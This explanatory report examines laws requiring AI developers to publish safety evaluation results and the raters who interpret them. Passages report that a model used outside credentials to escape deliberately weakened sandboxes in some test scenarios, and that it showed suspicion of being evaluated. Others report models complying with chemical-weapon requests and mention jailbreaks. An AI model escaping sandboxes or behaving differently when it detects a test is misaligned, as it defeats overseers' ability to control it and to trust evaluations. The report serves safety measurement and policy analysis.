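# Mandated disclosure of AI safety evaluation results and the rise of independent raters

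## Safety evaluations, disclosure and the parties who interpret them

Mandated disclosure of AI safety evaluations is regulation that requires the companies building the most capable AI models to publish information about how they test those models for danger. The government does not have to judge every model itself, because it relies partly on outsiders to read what the companies publish and hopes that some of them will turn it into comparisons and ratings that customers, insurers and legislators can use. Such disclosure rules are familiar from food labels and company accounts but are new in AI. It is unclear whether required publication, especially of standardised results that software can read, leads anyone to build such ratings, and what raters need to be accurate, independent and useful.

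The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer a threshold based on performance, which would cover any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. This threshold moves as the field advances, but it requires some agreement on how to measure performance. Such agreement is scarce, and there is even less agreement on how to measure safety.

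### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Developers run many of these tests, and outside organisations run others.

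Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided an example of a dangerous-capability test in November 2026. The test measured how many of 1,829 software flaws already found and published by others its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could find. The model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The score measures a skill that a company can use to patch its own code and a criminal can use to break into someone else's, so it doesn't show how the model will behave.

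A behaviour test directly measures what a model does. For the same release, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested model safeguards using WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions that serves as a stand-in for knowledge of chemical weapons. They rewrote the questions as requests an adversary might make while trying to build such a weapon. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, complied with 50% of the dangerous requests. Three other models of the period complied with fewer than 15%.

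A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail the person asking. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

### Before and after safeguards

Developers add safeguards by training a model to refuse certain requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Evaluators can therefore test the model with or without these safeguards, and the two results help answer different questions.

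*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), the position paper behind the chemistry experiment, defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. The post-mitigation model is the one customers normally use. A company may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case it has to make a separate "helpful-only" version for the pre-mitigation test.

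Results from the pre-mitigation model help to estimate how much harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards. They could do so with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the safeguards), by training the model further to remove them, or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Post-mitigation results indicate how well the safeguards work in normal use. Neither result is an upper limit on the danger, because testers may not draw out everything a model can do and someone may find a better jailbreak after the test.

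The FAR.AI experiment shows how knowledge or compliance results can mislead on their own. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the WMDP-Chem questions correctly, so a reader with only the knowledge scores would have treated them alike. On compliance, o1 fell in the same band as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had answered only 45% of the questions correctly. The compliance figures alone would not have revealed that difference in knowledge. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they used the harmless-looking questions as a proxy. They also chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily. The experiment therefore illustrates a way of reasoning but does not establish how safe those models were.

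The release decision depends on both kinds of result. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model with no dangerous capabilities and firm refusals is probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. If its refusals are weak, release may still be acceptable, but the developer should treat the weakness as a warning for its next, more capable model. A model with dangerous capabilities and firm refusals may be tolerable in a service the company controls, provided the company guards the weights. A model with dangerous capabilities and weak refusals needs stronger safeguards before any release.

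Anthropic's current products illustrate the distinction. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but that Fable, the widely available version, blocks high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research and passes those requests to a different Claude model. The bug-finding score for Mythos is therefore good evidence of what the underlying model can do, but not of what a Fable customer should expect. Regulators should not treat Fable's blocks as evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability.

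Bowen and colleagues surveyed what leading companies disclosed and identified three gaps. First, companies rarely evaluated both versions of a model, with and without safeguards. Second, their methods and terminology were not standardised. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused, and Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. Third, many results were too vague to inform policy. Meta's public account of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that left unclear which version it had tested. OpenAI's documentation for o1 was the exception, with figures for both versions. The survey covers models from 2024 and early 2025 that have since been replaced, so it is a poor guide to what companies do today, but the three gaps are still useful to check for in a disclosure.

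### Where results appear, and why two are hard to compare

Most developers' results appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Some laws also require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. Developers set out their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk in a separate document, the frontier AI framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Outside evaluators also publish reports. According to NPR, several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they answer questions about test conditions and their conflicts of interest.

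Google published a 14-page model card for its Gemini 4 Argon model and a 217-page safety and security report. The blogger thezvi went through both in *Gemini 4 Argon* and still found some scores impossible to interpret. In thezvi's reading, Google also compared the new model with different older models on different measures, so that the new one always came out ahead.

System cards from different companies are hard to compare because the companies run different tests. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an OpenAI system card, thezvi wished that every lab would run all the tests that any lab runs, partly so that their results could be compared. Even results from tests with the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. This may well have improved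 the test, but o3's score can't be compared with scores on the original, because lucky guesses raise scores much more on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones.

The o3 case comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who found no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability tests and proposed one for chemistry and biology. Their checklist amounts to a description of what a reader needs in order to interpret a score. It includes:

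- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
- the techniques that testers used to draw out the model's ability, which specialists call elicitation
- the number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- the performance of people on the same task, and who those people were

Without such details, a low score could mean that the model knows little, that the testers didn't push it hard, or that a safeguard blocked the questions. The problem extends beyond safety testing. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and concluded that reports on general-purpose AI often leave essential questions unanswered because developers report inconsistently.

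Developers have good reason to omit some details, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. But a hospital choosing between two models, or a legislator asking whether the industry is improving, needs results from the same test under the same conditions, and the documents seldom include them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind, which suggests that like-for-like comparisons between the two companies had been rare.

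### Comparison tools, raters, evaluators and auditors

An intermediary is any outside party that turns information about models into something others can use. The four kinds relevant here differ in what they work from and what they produce.

| Intermediary | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison tool | Results for several models | The results side by side, often with no verdict |
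| Rater | Test results, policies and other evidence | A grade, score or rank for a model or developer |
| Evaluator | Access to a model | New test results |
| Auditor | A developer's claims, records and practices, and a stated standard | A finding on whether the claims are true or the developer meets the standard |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Gray Swan, a security startup, is both an evaluator and the operator of a comparison tool. It runs the same tests on many companies' models and posts the results together in a public tracker, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Sources also use the terms differently. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. In their usage, an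 audit draws on both, as well as on deep access to non-public information.

Comparison tools and raters can work entirely from published documents, so they stand to gain most directly from a disclosure law. But this reliance is also a weakness, because they will miss whatever those documents omit. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They conclude that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust in frontier developers, and that auditors must see confidential material.

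Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, put more weight on publication. They argue that it can help consumers, the public and policymakers make better-informed decisions because the industry discloses so little. They also want clear standards for what companies publish and evaluation by third parties, under the motto "trust but verify". The disagreement is mostly about how much outsiders can learn from published information before someone needs access to the company itself.

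### From a duty to publish to a safer model

The argument that disclosure leads to safer models can fail at any of its six steps: a duty to publish, comparable data, intermediaries, ratings, decisions by users, and changes by developers.

A duty to publish yields comparable data only if the law requires actual results, not just descriptions of procedure, and if developers report the conditions of each test. Machine-readable results, in a structured format that software can read without human interpretation, would also help. They require a schema, which specifies the fields in a record and what each may contain. A schema would reduce the copying from long documents needed to build a comparison tool, but it would not make the results of different tests comparable.

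Intermediaries will appear only if somebody wants safety results compared and somebody pays for the work. To turn data into a rating, they need results they can trust and a defensible way to weigh different qualities against each other, such as strong bug-finding and a low rate of sandbox escapes. They also need enough independence to publish a bad grade.

Users will act on a rater's grade if they see it in time, understand it and can switch to another model. Developers will respond if the grade affects their sales enough, and if making a model safer is an easier way to earn a good grade than tuning it to the test. Brundage and colleagues describe how, when buyers lack credible information, careful developers bear the cost of their care while less careful ones make similar claims and spend less. A rating could correct this, but only to the extent that it reflects how careful developers actually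 are.

AI already offers direct evidence on the early steps, in the form of laws, documents and working intermediaries. Much of the evidence on the later steps comes from other sectors where, unlike in AI, people had usually agreed on how to define the published quantity before raters arrived. For example, they agreed on what a gram of salt was before anyone ranked foods, and on when a flight had landed before anyone ranked airlines.

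AI safety has no such unit yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. This problem may affect even the sandbox figures above. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could have occurred because the model detected the test.

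Disclosure rules may not need to wait until the science of AI testing is settled. McCaslin and colleagues note that clinical medicine and the social sciences faced similar problems and benefited from common reporting standards, which let researchers scrutinise and build on each other's work. Disclosure might help AI testing mature in the same way. But if a rule requires a particular test, developers may still have to report the score long after researchers have stopped believing it. A rule can avoid this by standardising how developers describe their tests (the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of runs), since those descriptions stay useful when researchers replace a test.

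## What developers of frontier models must publish

None of the main American or European laws in force in December 2026 requires a developer to publish results for named safety tests in a fixed format. California's SB 53 requires summaries of results but lets the developer choose the tests, the numbers and the layout. The EU's AI Act requires more evidence, but most of it goes to regulators. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, comes closest to a fixed format because one clause of its July 2026 text would require machine-readable summaries.

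*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The texts differ more in whom they cover, how quickly developers must report accidents, and how they penalize violations.

| Text | Status | Who carries the heavier duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
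|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same revenue threshold | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same revenue threshold | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
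| AI Act (EU) | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026 text) | Before Congress | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | 72 hours | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

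### California

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did under its frontier AI framework.

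SB 53 calls for "summaries" but does not prescribe any test or number. It also does not require the details on McCaslin and colleagues' checklist, such as which safeguards were active during a test or how well people perform on the same task. A company that published two hundred pages of scores and one that published a paragraph reporting that its model stayed below every danger threshold might both comply.

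The required summaries also only have to cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A model must risk contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers do not have to include other safety information, such as how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, even if a school wants to know.

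Large developers must publish the framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Raters can then judge a company against its own framework. But each company writes its own thresholds, so two models reported as "below threshold" can have quite different abilities.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Frontier developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, and the law exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests. A rater who works from public documents therefore can't see how a company assesses a model it has built but not released, even if that model is its most capable.

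Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a fairly good rule for raters because it lets them see that something was removed. But a company that has to publish only a summary may rarely need to redact, because it can leave out an awkward result as long as the summary isn't misleading.

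SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. A $1 million fine is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the prospect of a public lawsuit may deter them more.

An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by independent third parties, and LegiPlex's online summary, *Senate Bill 53*, still describes that duty. The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill, so California does not require any outside check of what developers disclose. A California Legislature analysis written after the amendments of 5 September 2025 lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports among the main duties, but no audit.

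### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

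New York's core publication duties follow California's. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, and new models will need transparency reports. Both states rely on summaries, so New York will not give raters standardised results either. But New York allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and charges large developers to fund the state's oversight.

New York does not require an independent audit, although sources disagree on this. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the law's obligations, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version omits the third-party audits of earlier drafts. The JD Supra article predates the amendment, which replaced the original statutory article with a new one. It also gives July 2027 as the effective date, where the codified law has 1 January.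 The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has ten sections, none of them headed as an audit requirement. Headings can't rule out an audit clause in another section, but lawyers who later compared the state laws found none.

One of the ten sections grants rulemaking authority. A New York regulator might be able to use it to set a common format for transparency reports without another legislative vote, depending on how far the authority extends.

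Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this annual audit has "no analog in California or New York law". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publication of the results. Raters will then have a regular public document about each large developer, written by someone other than the developer.

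A compliance audit can establish only whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, such as running the tests it promised before release. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, so a rater who treats a clean audit as evidence of a safe model would be rewarding the company for setting itself easy rules.

Wilson Sonsini (2026) report that the legislature largely modelled the rest of SB 315 on the California and New York laws, and its publication and redaction rules are likely to work similarly. Large developers must publish a framework and, before deployment, transparency reports that summarise their risk assessments. Again, the law does not require results in a fixed format. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's emergency management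 agency, and incident reports go to both the agency and the attorney general.

Wilson Sonsini's timetable groups the framework requirement with the audit requirement, separately from the provisions that start in January 2027. The delay may matter less than it seems, because the same companies already publish frameworks for California. Federal pressure could also lead developers to hire auditors before Illinois requires audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

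### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of these models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. No other law in force comes as close to requiring standard tests, but the Act doesn't name the tests or require providers to publish the results.

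The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The report covers the developer's risk assessment, its evaluations and its reasons for believing that the risks are acceptable. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

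The AI Office can therefore read evidence that would be valuable to a rater, and it can enforce its requests with a large fine. An outside rater gets a summary at best and has no right to demand one.

European law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The template has standard headings and fields, and the office can revise it without going back to the European Parliament. Safety results are harder to standardise than lists of data sources, but the template shows that a legislature can require a common form in an AI law and leave the form's contents to a specialist body.

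### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would include each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework and "the results of each such assessment". This requirement is broader than that of SB 53, which requires only summaries of assessments and only from large developers.

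Another clause requires "summaries described in this subsection" to be in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about the models. If it became law, it would be the first American requirement for machine-readable frontier safety reporting. But the subsection calls for a report containing information and doesn't describe any summaries. SB 53 uses "summaries" for the equivalent items, so the drafters may have carried the word over and meant the assessments and their results. The bill also doesn't define "machine-readable". A company could argue that a PDF with selectable text qualifies, which would leave raters no better off than they are with today's system cards.

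Section 3(e) could fix this by allowing a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for publications and reports. The Under Secretary could then list required fields, such as the model version, the safeguards in force and the number of test runs. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could make every developer run the same test. The Under Secretary also "may" prescribe formats but is not required to. Because the office "shall" issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, it would have reason to leave the formats until later if it were busy.

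Large developers would also hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor's report would cover:

- whether the developer had substantially complied, and any material departures from the framework
- the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the information reviewed
- the people involved and their conflicts of interest

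Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The statement of methods would be especially useful to a rater, because an audit based on interviews deserves less confidence than one based on test logs.

The bill's public registry would be less useful to raters because it would contain no test results. Large developers would file a statement with their names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of those who had filed. Raters could use the list to identify which companies to cover.

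The bill allows redactions on grounds similar to California's, with one important addition, a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company might use this to withhold a description of the filters that were active during a test, which a rater needs in order to interpret a low score. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, while California only requires the company to keep one. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks would go to the Under Secretary confidentially, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

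Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the new version would let more protective state laws stand, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws, and describe it as the least prescriptive of three serious bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Neither account mentions changes to the machine-readable clause or the power over formats, so their July wording may have changed.

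A federal format that displaced state rules would have given raters one kind of document to process, but it would have removed the Illinois audit and prevented California from strengthening its own law. The revised bill would instead let states require more detail than the federal government does, and a company would probably find it easiest to publish one report that satisfied the strictest state.

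### Flexible prose or fixed fields

Legislators have had reasons to avoid fixed formats, because tests go out of date quickly and statutes are slow to change. A law that named the original ProtocolQA, for instance, would have held OpenAI to it after the company moved to a harder version. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't write a single testing method into law. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law can. Fathom has championed the bill's approach, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the argument about speed is sound.

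OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal legislation called for comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint, arguing that these reports depend on methodologies that don't exist yet. If a regulator required a single "bioweapons risk score" now, companies would produce it using different tests and different levels of effort. The scores would look comparable but mean very little. A buyer might be worse off with them than with a long report, which makes the differences in testing hard to ignore.

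A company that reports in free prose can choose which tests to mention and which older model to compare the new one against. Required fields make omissions visible. Readers would notice a blank box for "number of test runs", but they might not notice that a 200-page report leaves the number out. Required fields would also help enforcement, because an attorney general can easily show that a field is empty but would struggle to prove that a summary was too thin.

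The objections are strongest against prescribed tests and scores, while the benefits come largely from standard descriptions of how a company tested. A legislature could require those descriptions now and let an agency revise the requirements. Raters still couldn't rank models on a common scale, but they could tell which results came from tests similar enough to compare.

### What a rater can extract today

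SB 53 lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a larger document such as a system card, so raters in California's new regime will often work from documents like those Google published for Gemini 4 Argon. The law requires such documents to state certain facts, including the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and extent of outside evaluation. Once a rater has found these facts in the text, putting them in a table beside the same facts for OpenAI or Anthropic would take little judgement. Only the extent of outside evaluation has much bearing on safety, and "extent" could mean anything from a week of limited access to months of testing.

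Google's scores are harder to use. A rater could copy them but couldn't treat the reported improvements as a trend because, as thezvi noticed, the comparisons shift. To reconstruct a trend, the rater would need Google's earlier reports, and Google would need to have run the same tests in the same way each time.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are easier to work with. A rater could take three figures from the sandbox test described earlier: the escape rate, the number of scenarios and the change since an earlier Claude model. But the rater couldn't place Gemini 4 Argon on the same scale, because Anthropic built the scenarios itself and SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to share them or Google to run them.

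## Turning published results into comparable data

Two testers can run the same test on the same model and get very different scores. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. A comparison tool that copied both numbers would show a 15-point gap without indicating that the software had caused it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that every score needs a record of how the tester obtained it.

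They propose a schema for such records and host a public repository of them. Each record is a JSON file, a text file of labelled fields that software can read directly. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks (tests with fixed questions and scoring). These results originally appeared in 31 formats.

### What a record contains

An Every Eval Ever record has five blocks. The source block shows who produced the result, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the number from a paper or leaderboard. Raters need this information so that they don't count a company's own score as independent confirmation.

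The model block identifies the model and records whether the tester used a hosted service or ran the model on their own machines. The same model can give different answers on different services, but 98% of the repository's entries omit the service or mark it as unknown.

The settings block describes how the model generated its answers, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum length of an answer. Contributors leave a field empty if they don't know the setting, because a default value would look like the one actually used.

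The results block records the score, its range and uncertainty, and whether a higher number is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic output but poor on a measure of correct code. The name of a measure can also be ambiguous. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count N in words and others in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. On one standard text, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token, although the total error was the same.

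The last block is an optional companion file of item-level data, which lists each question, the model's answer and the score for that answer.

Batzner and colleagues made few fields in their schema mandatory. Generation settings are optional because many existing results lack them and would otherwise have been excluded. A law could be stricter, since a developer reporting a test it has just run should know the settings.

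### A record for an invented safety test

Suppose that an imaginary developer, Larkfield, tests whether its new model will help people make chemical weapons. Its record might look like this:

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tester and relationship | Larkfield, first party |
| Source | Date of test | 3 November 2026 |
| Model and access | Model version | lark-2-2026-10-28 |
| Model and access | Access | Developer's internal service |
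| Settings | Temperature and answer limit | 1.0; 8,000 tokens |
| Settings | Safeguards | Refusal training on, filters off |
| Results | Test | ChemRequests 1.2, 400 requests |
| Results | Measure | Share of requests the model complied with; lower is better |
| Results | Score | 0.04, standard error 0.01 |
| Item-level data | Companion file | Withheld as hazardous |

If Larkfield leaves out "lower is better", a program that sorts scores from highest to lowest will place Lark 2 below models that comply with half the requests. If it leaves out the number of requests, a reader can't tell whether 4% means 16 dangerous answers out of 400 or one out of 25. Leaving out the limit on answer length could be just as misleading, because a tester who cuts off every answer after 100 tokens will see few complete weapon recipes.

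The safeguards entry matters most. Larkfield switched its filters off, so its 4% reflects only the model's own refusals. A rival model with weaker refusals might score 1% with its filters on and look safer, even though someone who bypassed those filters could get more help from it.

Published results can come from tests run on different versions of a model, with different safeguards in place. SecureBio, which designs biology tests for AI models, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the service's biological content filters disabled. The model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. A rater who listed those results beside those of a rival's finished product, tested with its filters on, would be comparing models tested under different conditions.

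Every Eval Ever has no top-level field for safeguards. Contributors can describe them under "additional details", but software can't rely on finding them there. A regulator that adopted the schema for safety results would have to fix this first.

### What public records leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information public results include. They combined Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and reconciled the different names that sources use for the same model. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Software then checked each entry for missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting scores.

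Of 50,461 entries, each giving one model's result on one measure of one benchmark, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test. For most tests, the check covered only temperature and maximum answer length, and each was missing from more than 90% of entries. For tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), the check also covered the testing plan and the limits on the agent, and no entry gave either.

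On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, compared with 0.0% for developers. Many entries come from leaderboards, so some testers may have documented their settings somewhere that the collection didn't reach. But a rater who relies on software would have the same difficulty finding those settings.

Independent confirmation was also rare. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% showed a difference that large, perhaps because many of the reporters used different measures and their scores could not be compared.

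Disagreement was common in this small sample, but the 51.9% figure doesn't mean that half of all AI scores are wrong. The threshold also isn't adjusted for chance, and two changed answers on a 30-question test are enough to cross it.

Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% of agent test results. Outsiders can run a public safety benchmark themselves, but they usually can't rerun the private weapons tests in a system card.

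The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind both projects, follows rules that raters could copy. According to its paper *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the coalition never estimates a missing score, never merges a developer's result with an outsider's, and displays empty fields next to full ones. A rater who filled gaps with an average would reward companies for withholding their worst results.

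### STREAM's closer look at chemical and biological tests

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological benchmarks, goes into more detail, with 28 criteria in six categories: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

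Some of the criteria cover information beyond a score and its settings. For instance, developers should state what score would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that threshold before running the test. Otherwise a company could decide that a score was low enough after seeing it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion fully or in part, but none satisfied the other seven. No report included a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or specified the evidence that would have changed its conclusions. The reports date from spring 2025, and companies' reporting may have improved since.

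The omissions were often easy to fix. Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google's chart compared its model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google's six results, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

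The answer format affected scores on the virology test, as it had on ProtocolQA. OpenAI used a version in which models chose a single correct option, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. A field for the answer format would have shown readers that OpenAI had used the easier version, but detecting o3's improvement required a second test.

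### Releasing every question and answer

A total score can hide faults in the test itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore proposes that testers publish each question, the model's answer and the score for that answer in a standard format. To show this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

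They used it to examine bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction with questions such as what a wolf called Emily is afraid of. They grouped the questions by which models got them right. Every question in one group had the answer "sheep", and nearly every question in another had the answer "wolf". If the test measured only deduction, the groups should not have differed by animal. The scores partly reflected which animal a model tended to name, and nobody could have discovered this from the totals.

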